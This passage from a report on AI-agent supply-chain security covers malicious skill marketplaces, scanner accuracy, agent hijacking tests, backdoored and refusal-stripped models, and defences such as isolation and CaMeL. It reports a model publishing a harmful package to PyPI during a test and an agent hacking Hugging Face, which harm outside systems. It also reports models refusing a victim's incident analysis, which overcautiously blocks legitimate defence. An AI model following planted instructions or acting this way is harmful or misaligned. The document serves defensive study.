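| Nx packages | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| postmark-mcp | No | Yes | No |
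| Trivy's GitHub component | Unclear | Yes | No |
| LiteLLM | Only if earlier releases had such records | Yes | Yes |
| Mastra | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry for Nx is "mostly" because its editor extension fetched the latest version regardless of which version the user's project specified. Fixed versions do best overall because all six attacks changed something that people already used. They would not have protected a new user who installed postmark-mcp after it became malicious and then stayed on that version. Everyone also has to update eventually, and someone must then judge whether the new version is safe.

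### Scanning on ClawHub

In February 2026 OpenClaw explained how VirusTotal would screen new skills on ClawHub. ClawHub bundles each skill's files, calculates the bundle's fingerprint and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the bundle, ClawHub uploads the whole bundle, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they do. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

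OpenClaw warned that this would not catch everything, since a harmful instruction in ordinary language does not match the signature of any known virus. Unit 42 later found five malicious skills on ClawHub, which supports the warning but doesn't show what share of malicious skills were missed. OpenClaw banned the accounts involved after Unit 42 reported them.

The set of scanners ClawHub uses has changed since February. In November, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) listed them as NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and ClawHub's own set of rules. An undated page on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, lists only SkillSpector and the rules, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 making the final judgement. A skill that passed in February may therefore have passed a different test from one approved in November.

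VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announces a second AI-based assessment of Visual Studio Code extensions. The malicious version of Amazon Q reached its users as one of these extensions.

### How often scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills, using the latest public version of each on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal mainly checks for known malware and disreputable web addresses. A static scanner searches the text and code for risky patterns. SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions and access look dangerous. All six researchers work for NVIDIA or the OpenClaw Foundation, so they were partly assessing their own tools.

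At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills (52.8%), but all three flagged only 468 (0.69%). Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner.

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills and VirusTotal only 7.7%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the two would have shared only 15.9% of the skills that either one flagged. The actual overlap was 9.4%. VirusTotal and the static scanner make a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225 and 4,434. Both flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 343 expected by chance.

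The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. A language model reaches ClawHub's final verdict from the scanners' results and information about the publisher. It judged 206 skills "malicious". VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these, SkillSpector had flagged only 14, and no scanner had flagged 50. The pattern reversed among the 25,504 skills judged "suspicious", of which SkillSpector had flagged 75.3%.

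These verdicts can't show which scanner is right, because no human checked them for the study. SkillSpector and the final verdict also both depend partly on a language model, so they may share mistakes.

SkillSpector's warnings are often based on what a skill can reach, not what its author intends. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got a risk score of 100 but a final verdict of "clean", because its behaviour is openly disclosed. The accounting firm's meeting skill could easily get the same warning.

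Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers with several years of security experience each labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. A scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a flag, while VirusTotal caught 25% and static analysis caught 22%. The reviewers would also have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

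The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, so these percentages are not detection rates for malware. They also apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose files matched an archived copy from March, and that pool may not be typical of the marketplace. Still, they show that a clean result from all three scanners is weak evidence that a careful reader would find nothing to worry about.

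### False alarms when malicious skills are rare

Suppose 160 of a marketplace's 100,000 skills are malicious, close to the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported. A scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise 152 correct alarms and about 998 false ones, so only 13% of its alarms would be correct. It would also miss eight malicious skills.

The 95% and 1% are invented for illustration. Yang and colleagues measured real rates for six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The six include all four open-source detectors they studied that public marketplaces use. The table applies some of their results to the same imaginary marketplace. The names in brackets are the language models the detectors used.

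| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 152 | about 1,000 | 13% |
| skill-vetter (Qwen3.6) | 93.0% | 6.3% | 149 | about 6,300 | 2.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (GPT-5.4) | 86.1% | 8.5% | 138 | about 8,500 | 1.6% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner (Qwen3.6) | 95.1% | 17.8% | 152 | about 17,800 | 0.8% |
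| SkillSpector (GPT-5.4) | 94.2% | 22.2% | 151 | about 22,200 | 0.7% |
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% | 12 | 0 | 100% |

If each alarm took a person ten minutes to review, the invented scanner would create about five weeks of work and skill-vetter more than six months. ClawHub's own rules would create hardly any, but they miss 148 of the 160 malicious skills. They wrongly flagged none of the 591 harmless skills tested, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless skills, or about 500 in this marketplace, would still have a 5% chance of the same result.

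False alarms may be even more common in practice. Yang and colleagues collected the reports that ClawHub publishes and found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills. If the careful counts are right about how rare malicious skills are, nearly all of the skills it flagged must be harmless. Users who see warnings on almost half of all skills will probably learn to ignore them.

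The team also looked into why the detectors made mistakes. The most common cause of false alarms, at 36% of the findings they examined, was access to passwords, settings or similar data that the skill needed for its work. For example, one detector blocked a telephone skill for sending its access key to the company that issued it. In 151 of skill-vetter's 177 missed attacks, counted across three language models, the model identified the harmful content but dismissed it. Such errors of judgement are partly fixable. When the team rewrote skill-vetter's instructions, its overall accuracy score improved in eight of nine test settings.

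Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills behind the one-in-627 estimate and confirmed only 95 as intended to harm the user. With that stricter count, the hypothetical scanner would raise about 11 false alarms for every correct one. They also removed duplicates from the 703 real malicious skills in MalSkillBench, which left 193. VirusTotal's good score on those 703 may therefore be partly due to recognising the same attack many times.

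### An attention-based detector

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) looked for a cheaper way to scan a whole marketplace. They reasoned that a planted instruction can hijack a model only if it receives some of the model's attention. Their detector runs a small model over the skill and selects the five passages that receive the most attention. A larger model then assesses only those passages.

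In a laboratory test, the detector caught 11 of 21 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 120 harmless ones. The larger model caught 10 when it judged every passage, and a difference of one skill doesn't show that selecting passages improves detection.

The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for about $34. Having the larger model read every skill in full would have cost about $76. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and classed 131 as malicious, 80 as tools for attack or security testing and 27 as false alarms. The other 121 remained in dispute.

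The reported precision of 83% excludes the disputed skills and the attack tools. If none of those count as malicious, only 36% of the flags were correct. Of the 131 malicious skills, the attention-based detector found 109, and the same large model reading each skill in full found 81. Each method found some that the other missed, and at these prices a marketplace could easily run both.

Etteib and colleagues report that their detector caught 62 of 65 malicious skills in a smaller sample, while SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10 (15%). But they drew the sample from skills that their own methods had flagged, so it could not include any that only the other scanners would have caught. Yang and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner caught 36% without a language model and between 88% and 95% with one, which suggests that the 15% reflects the sample and the settings more than the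 scanner's full ability.

### Content that changes after the review

A scanner checks a skill only as it is at the time of the scan. In June 2026 AIR, the company that later disclosed Plugin4Shell, reported that its harmless test skill had reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. Every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill as safe, and a popular skill collection had accepted it. The skill took some of its instructions from an outside web page, which AIR changed after the skill passed the checks. The new instructions only collected the user's email address.

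The Hacker News (2026) warns that the figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR, which was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. The weakness exists even if that figure is wrong. ClawHub's daily scans might not catch such a change, because the skill's own files stay the same.

The remedy is to treat outside instructions as part of the skill. A reviewer can check them and store a fixed copy with the skill, and the agent's network rules can block pages that nobody has reviewed. The Hacker News also advises companies to find out which skills their agents already use, supply new ones from a single source they control, and check them again whenever anything changes. A scan is still only one layer of defence, because an attacker can keep revising a skill until it passes.

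### Isolation and least privilege

Some bad components will pass every check, and the damage they do then depends on what the agent can reach. Isolation limits this access by running the agent in a container, a virtual machine or a separate user account that contains only what it needs. VirusTotal recommends blocking all outgoing connections except approved ones. A malicious invoice skill could then read the firm's invoices but not send them to an unapproved server. The rule would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which added a recipient to mail the agent was allowed to send.

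Isolation only works if people leave it on. CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* notes that OpenClaw's sandbox is optional and argues that users will turn off a sandbox that breaks too many skills or keeps asking for confirmation. But isolation can also reduce interruptions. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that isolating Claude Code had cut its permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work freely inside the sandbox. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the isolation prevented.

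Isolation can also fail. Trent recounts that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed security tests in which its models had reached the real internet. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI while treating the test as a simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. No outsider had tampered with the model, but a compromised agent could have used the same internet access.

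eSecurity Planet describes coding-agent flaws, including one that let an attacker bypass Gemini CLI's limits on running commands. That flaw received the maximum severity score, 10 out of 10. An agent's own restrictions are therefore not enough, and the computer it runs on should enforce the limits as well.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The accounting firm could let its assistant read mail and write drafts but have an employee send them. The invoice skill could have access only to the invoice folder. This takes the firm some time each day, but a hijacked assistant could not send a false invoice on its own.

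Credentials that expire quickly limit the harm from theft. VirusTotal recommends giving an agent a separate short-lived credential for each task instead of leaving permanent keys in a settings file. Malware can still use a stolen credential until it expires, so each one should also grant as little access as possible.

Trent describes a case from September 2026 in which an attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session at a software company. The assistant recommended a malicious package, which stole GitHub credentials. The attacker then released a worm that spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories. If each credential had given access to only one repository, the worm would have spread much less easily.

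### Approval of risky actions

Many agents ask for permission before they do something risky. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 93% of such requests. That would be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless, but approving so many also gets people into the habit of clicking yes.

Approval also depends on the screen showing users what they need to know. A user of postmark-mcp could have carefully checked the recipient of every email and still approved the theft. A hurried person might approve the routine-looking setup steps that agents carried out in *AgentTrap*.

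It seems better to ask rarely, and about actions that are hard to undo. The accounting firm could require an employee to confirm any new bank account by calling the supplier on a number already in the firm's records. This would work whether the false account number came from a backdoored model, a malicious skill or a stranger's email.

### Separating untrusted text from commands

Written policies and warnings only partly protected agents in the hijacking experiments. Some researchers have therefore tried to design agents that keep untrusted text separate from commands.

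CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses two language models. The first writes a plan from the user's request and never reads untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the plan. The second, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only the information the plan requires, such as a date or an amount. The software around the models records where each piece of information came from and, before every action, checks whether the rules allow the action to use it.

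Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested the CaMeL defence in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. On AgentDojo, a set of everyday office tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The loss of seven percentage points is a small sacrifice for a firm that handles mail from strangers.

The guarantee covers the steps the agent takes, but not whether the information it reads is true. If an email contains a false account number, the second model may extract it correctly, and only a separate rule or a human check would stop the payment. CaMeL also doesn't suit skills. As Etteib and colleagues explain, a skill is meant to instruct the planning model, so CaMeL can't keep the skill's text away from that model. CaMeL could protect the accounting firm from a malicious email but not from a malicious invoice skill.

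Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from 2025, is a simpler guideline. It lists three abilities: processing untrustworthy input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of them unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. The accounting firm's assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' mail, opens client files and sends messages. The firm could let it read the mail and the files but require an employee to approve everything it sends.

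This rule would affect many existing skills, since about one in ten of the listings that Pandey and colleagues studied combined three similar abilities. But the rule is untested design advice, so its success rate is unknown. An agent with only two of the abilities can still do harm. For example, one that reads mail from strangers and can delete files could cause a serious loss without access to private data. The firm also has to enforce the rule through the agent's actual permissions, because a written policy won't stop a malicious script.

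### Protected memory and recovery

Instruction and memory files need extra protection because tampering with them persists after the session ends. VirusTotal recommends making an agent's standing instructions read-only by default, monitoring them for changes and reviewing any edit as carefully as new code. An agent that couldn't save notes would be less useful, since it couldn't remember, for example, that a client prefers invoices on the first of the month. A sensible compromise is to lock the standing instructions and let the agent keep notes in a separate file.

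The mind virus experiments give some support for this, since planted text spread more often from SOUL.md than from an ordinary file. But the experiments did not include a locked SOUL.md, so the benefit of locking it is unclear.

A malicious component can leave behind more than text in the instruction and memory files. Trent describes malware that altered coding agents' settings so that it would run again at the start of a session. Those settings are stored outside the malicious package and can remain after its removal.

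The accounting firm would therefore have to disconnect its assistant and restore the settings, instructions and memory from backups made before the attack. It would then reinstall each component from a version it had checked. If it suspected the model, it would have to replace that too. It should also cancel every credential the assistant could reach, all at once and from a different computer. Trivy's team left some old credentials working after the first theft, and the attacker came back.

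To find out what was stolen, the firm should check records the assistant could not change, such as the mail provider's list of sent messages. Choosing which backup to restore may be the hardest part, because a planted note can stay in memory for weeks before it does any harm, and restoring a backup made during that time would bring it back.

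## Whether open models and components are riskier than closed ones

People arguing about the safety of open AI often merge three questions: whether anyone can download the model's weights, whether the agent's other parts come from public sources, and which country the model's developer is in. The answer to one doesn't determine the others. OpenClaw is an open-source harness, but people can run it with Claude, whose weights are closed. OpenAI, an American company, has published an open-weight model called gpt-oss. Anysphere built the proprietary Composer 2 model for its commercial coding product, Cursor, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

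### Open and closed weights

Anyone can alter an open-weight model and publish the result under another name. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, argues that such copies are far harder to trace than telecoms equipment, because each carries the original's training into new products with no disclosure of where it came from. Altering a model can also be cheap. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays the committees' figure of $4,400 for cutting one Chinese model's refusals of harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. That alteration removed safeguards rather than planting a backdoor, but Syros and colleagues used a single data-centre chip to plant one.

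Customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, so a stranger can't give them an altered copy. An attacker would have to break into the developer's systems or poison its training data. Users of open weights can get much of the same protection by downloading from the original developer and checking the file's fingerprint, but these steps don't help the many people who download repackaged versions.

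The developer of a closed model can also replace a faulty version for every customer at once, while nobody can recall a downloaded file. The House committees add that replacing a model can take months, though their own evidence is more mixed. The delivery company DoorDash told them that it could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could move most other uses to another model almost immediately. The delay comes from how deeply DoorDash had built the model into its software, so a closed model in the same position might take as long to replace. The lack of a recall is a bigger problem for the accounting firm, which might never hear that its model was faulty.

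On the other hand, nobody can change a downloaded model without the user's knowledge, for the same reason that nobody can recall it. If the firm tests its downloaded model in March, it is still running the same model in June. A closed provider can change its model or the filters around it between those dates, usually for good reasons, and the firm's test results may no longer apply.

The developers of closed models seldom publish their training data, which weakens the objection that open-weight models don't disclose theirs. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, warns that nobody can certify even a mid-sized model as free of backdoors. This is equally true of closed models, and their customers can't run the backdoor scanners that need the weights, so they have to trust the developer's own checks. Undisclosed training data is a reason to prefer fully open models, such as Olmo 3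 and Apertus 1.5, to both open-weight and closed ones.

For a small user, the clearest advantage of closed models is monitoring. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running a downloaded model must provide their own access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing. The provider of a closed model can do some of this centrally, and might notice the same strange tool call across many customers' sessions. A bank can afford a security team to watch its own model, but a small accounting firm probably has nobody who reads logs.

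A provider with this central view also receives the firm's client letters. With a downloaded model, the data can stay on the user's machines, although a hijacked agent can still send it elsewhere. Even the House committees, which are hostile to Chinese models, accept part of this argument. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they think hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go directly to China.

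Local control can also help defenders. In July 2026, an agent built with OpenAI's technology hacked the model marketplace Hugging Face. According to *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack data with leading American models, but they refused because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. The case is good evidence that a provider's safeguards can hinder a victim's response, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 is easier or harder to hijack.

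Much official criticism of open weights concerns misuse, the deliberate use of a model to attack others. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never past those of protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor, though they accept that the model's abilities can help defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. These findings are relevant to how many capable attackers there are, but they don't show that someone who runs an open-weight model is more likely to have it turned against them.

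### Government tests of agent hijacking

The most relevant official comparisons come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three open-weight DeepSeek models. It planted malicious instructions in material that agents read during their tasks. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as those using "U.S. frontier models". In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

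The 12-fold difference is large, but it is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If the American models obeyed 1% of the time, R1-0528 obeyed 12% of the time, and if they obeyed 5% of the time, it obeyed 60%. CAISI's announcement also doesn't list the American models used in this comparison. The full evaluation included gpt-oss, which has open weights, so the 12-fold figure may not be a clean comparison between open and closed models.

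By contrast, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of 31 publicly known attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. Agents worked in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, where CAISI planted the attacks. The test covered four harmful tasks and three places to hide the instruction. For each model, CAISI found the most effective attack on one set of cases, then measured how often that attack worked on new ones.

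CAISI then ran an automated search for new attacks tailored to each model, five times per model, using one harmful task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. This second test deserves more weight because a model can learn to resist well-known attacks without resisting new ones. In an earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models, CAISI found that new attacks raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%.

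The table compares the conditions of the two evaluations.

| | DeepSeek, 2025 | GLM-5.2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1; gpt-oss | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 |
| Closed models | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Harness | Not named in the announcement | A simple agent that alternates reasoning and tool calls |
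| Safeguards around closed models | Not described in the announcement | On, as in the public versions |
| Safeguards around open models | Not described in the announcement | None added |

Differences in safeguards are the main difficulty in the GLM-5.2 comparison. CAISI tested the closed models as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had added, and the open models as downloaded, with nothing added. This fairly tests what the accounting firm would have on its first day, but it can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the filters, and an organisation could put filters around an open model too. CAISI also didn't test Z.ai's own online service, and warns that results there might differ. Running the same attacks on the downloaded GLM-5.2 and on Z.ai's service would show how much of the gap comes from the service around the model.

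The 2025 evaluation probably had a similar imbalance. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says the testers ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' services. They could have done this only with the open-weight models, because outsiders can't download GPT-5 or Opus 4.

CAISI's other recent evaluations of open-weight models don't report hijacking results. In November 2025, CAISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and political censorship. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost, and CAISI (2026) placed the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well Kimi K3 could attack other systems. For that assessment, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' extra safeguards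 to find the limits of their abilities.

GLM-5.2 also shows that a model's willingness to help attackers is a poor guide to how easily they can hijack it. In CAISI's assessment, it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser's software, yet it resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models tested.

AgentTrap, a benchmark of malicious skills, also tested open and closed models, all in the same minimal harness. The three open-weight models carried out 58 to 75 of the 91 attacks, and the four closed ones carried out 17 to 55. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-Next (58), was close to the worst closed one, GPT-5.3 Codex (55). Changing the harness made a large difference to some of the closed models' results.

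Together, the tests suggest that recent open-weight models resist hijacking less well than the best closed ones, at least as people normally get them. They don't show that publishing the weights is the cause. In the hijacking tests and in AgentTrap, the closed models were all American and the open-weight ones all Chinese, except perhaps gpt-oss. The companies also differ in how much they spend on training models to resist planted instructions. GLM-5.2's results suggest that an open-weight developer can narrow the gap.

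### Insecure code and political subjects

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike changed only the description of who or what the code was for. With no such description, 19% of the answers contained severe security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

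This looks rather like a backdoor, since a phrase unrelated to the task makes the model do harm that the user doesn't ask for and may not notice. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, raises the possibility in its title that the harm is intentional. But CrowdStrike measured how often flaws occurred, which can't show why they did.

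The small size of the effect is one reason to doubt that it was deliberate. In the experiments on altered weights, the planted backdoors usually worked in most trials and almost never without their trigger. DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously flawed code in about a fifth of cases even when the prompt didn't mention Tibet, and mentioning it added about eight percentage points. A saboteur might prefer a small effect because it is harder to notice, so this doesn't rule out intent. But an innocent explanation would be less plausible if the flaws had appeared almost only when Tibet was mentioned.

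CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line had taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check this against the training data, because the company hasn't published it. With the data, researchers could search for examples that pair those words with insecure code. Finding many would support the charge of sabotage, while finding only political material would support CrowdStrike's explanation.

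A test from October 2026 found a similar pattern in another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application when told that the customer was an American defence contractor instead of a Chinese one. This figure is relative, so if half of the applications written for the Chinese contractor were hackable, about 60% of those written for the American one would be.

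*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) is Hirundo's own account of the test, and the company sells modifications to models. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the applications were 28% more likely to expose each user's secrets to all the others. Telling the model to write secure code did not remove the gap for the American contractor. Hirundo then edited the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the edited model produced working applications as often as the original.

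If Hirundo is right, the political training and the insecure code are connected, which fits CrowdStrike's explanation of DeepSeek's behaviour. This connection doesn't rule out a deliberate backdoor, because one aimed at political opponents might use the same parts of the model. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in finding a problem that it can fix.

Outsiders could investigate and edit Qwen3-Coder because its weights are public. With a closed model, they could have measured the gap through the developer's service, but only the developer could have repaired it. However, Hirundo's repaired version is an altered copy on Hugging Face, so anyone who downloads it has to trust Hirundo as well as Alibaba.

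Users can protect themselves without settling the question of intent. A company that uses either model to write software should test the finished code for flaws, particularly if the company's name or customers might affect the result. Testing makes sense with any model, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote plenty of flawed code even when the prompts weren't political.

### Open and closed components

An agent that uses a closed model can still be compromised through its other components. Claude Code and Codex use closed-weight models, but both load third-party plugins, and the Plugin4Shell flaw let an attacker replace approved plugins in both. An agent with a closed model can install a malicious skill from ClawHub or depend on a compromised version of LiteLLM just as easily as one with an open model. Most of the malicious skills in the marketplace studies would work with any model, because their main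 purpose was to get a program installed.

Both open and closed components can be compromised, although the reported attacks of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved open-source projects. Attackers exploited features of open development. For example, Nx's build system ran a check on changes proposed by strangers, and Amazon Q's attacker got malicious code into a public repository. But SolarWinds' software was closed, and intruders still put malicious code in one of its updates. A vendor's private build system can have the same problems with stolen tokens and excessive permissions.

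Open projects may also account for most recorded incidents because outsiders can see what went wrong. Microsoft noticed that Mastra's new release had no matching change in the public source code. Users of a closed product couldn't have made that comparison and would have had to wait for the vendor to notice the problem and tell them. Public code helps only if someone checks it, and checking LiteLLM's repository would not have revealed the attack because the repository stayed clean. No study seems to have compared how often attackers compromise open and closed components that do the same job, so the incident reports can't show which kind is safer.

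### The developer's country and the House report

People worry about Chinese models partly because of what the Chinese government could make a developer do, which is separate from whether the weights are open. CNAS (2026), a Washington security policy think tank, describes harm arising either from the Communist Party using AI systems directly or from cheap open-weight models spreading so widely that other countries depend on them. In its view, widespread adoption would create openings for Chinese intelligence "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

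On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of these models. The inquiry began in April and examined the models' origin, data and training, according to the accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committees obtained documents and briefings from three companies and consulted AI developers, security executives, researchers and federal agencies. They also received classified briefings, which outsiders can't assess.

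Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. Both companies said they had not paid any Chinese developer. Anysphere's use of a Moonshot model became public only after an independent developer identified it.

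These examples show that Chinese models are widely used and that customers may not know it, but none, as reported, involves a tampered model or a hijacked agent. The committees' evidence of danger comes from other sources, including the research on insecure code and an advisory from three US security agencies. In the advisory, the agencies accuse six Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale. If true, this is a serious commercial and political grievance, but copying a rival's abilities doesn't make a model more likely to act against its user.

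The committees compare the situation with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison fits the cost of replacing widespread technology, but it fits espionage less well. A telecoms supplier usually keeps maintaining and updating its equipment, whereas a downloaded model can run with no connection to its developer, so any hidden behaviour would have to be in the weights already or arrive with the next version. Using the developer's own online service carries a much greater espionage risk, because the developer receives every request and can change the model at any time.

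The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the federal ban would allow narrow exceptions.

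The provenance standard and the bill of materials would be useful whatever the developer's nationality. With them, Cursor's customers would have known what Composer 2 was built on, and they would help a company find a compromised model from any country. A ban by country would remove one possible source of deliberate backdoors, but it would not protect against a stranger's altered copy of an American model. It would also be hard to enforce without the provenance records, because people can easily rename a model.

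None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies supported the report and said companies put lower costs ahead of security. The main published objection from China came before the report, when the committees asked DoorDash for documents. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and warned it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with its own political purpose, but the point about costs is reasonable, since the committees also conclude that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

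### Official guidance and legal duties

Advice from national cyber agencies mostly concerns what an agent can access and what it trusts, which matters for both open and closed systems. The NSA's warning that an approved MCP server can later gain new capabilities applies whichever model an agent uses. So does the British proposal to treat every language model as an assistant that outsiders can trick. If the accounting firm followed this advice, it would limit its assistant's access to mail and client files before considering whether its model was open.

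Legal duties depend more on who supplies a component, and whether they do so commercially, than on whether it is open. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to take care that the components in their products, including open-source ones, don't undermine security. The act doesn't apply to volunteers who publish software without any commercial activity. Foundations and other organisations that provide lasting support for open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties than manufacturers. They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but they can't be fined for failing to do so. The act set the reporting duties to start in September 2026 and most of the others in December 2027.

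The EU's AI Act, which covers the models themselves, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training data, as developers of closed models must. The summary is useful to copyright holders, but nobody could use it to find 250 poisoned documents, which is the same weakness that Schneier saw in descriptions of datasets.

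Marketplaces are a harder case. War on the Rocks argues that someone has to be responsible for harm from hosting or publishing open-weight models, and points out that app stores and cloud providers already screen software to some extent. It accepts that lawmakers would have to decide how much checking is enough and how to divide liability between the host and the developer. It would be practical to require marketplaces to scan files for malware and act quickly on reports, since several already do both. But they could not guarantee that hosted models contain no backdoors, and requiring them to might leave open-weight models available only from companies rich enough to take the legal risk.
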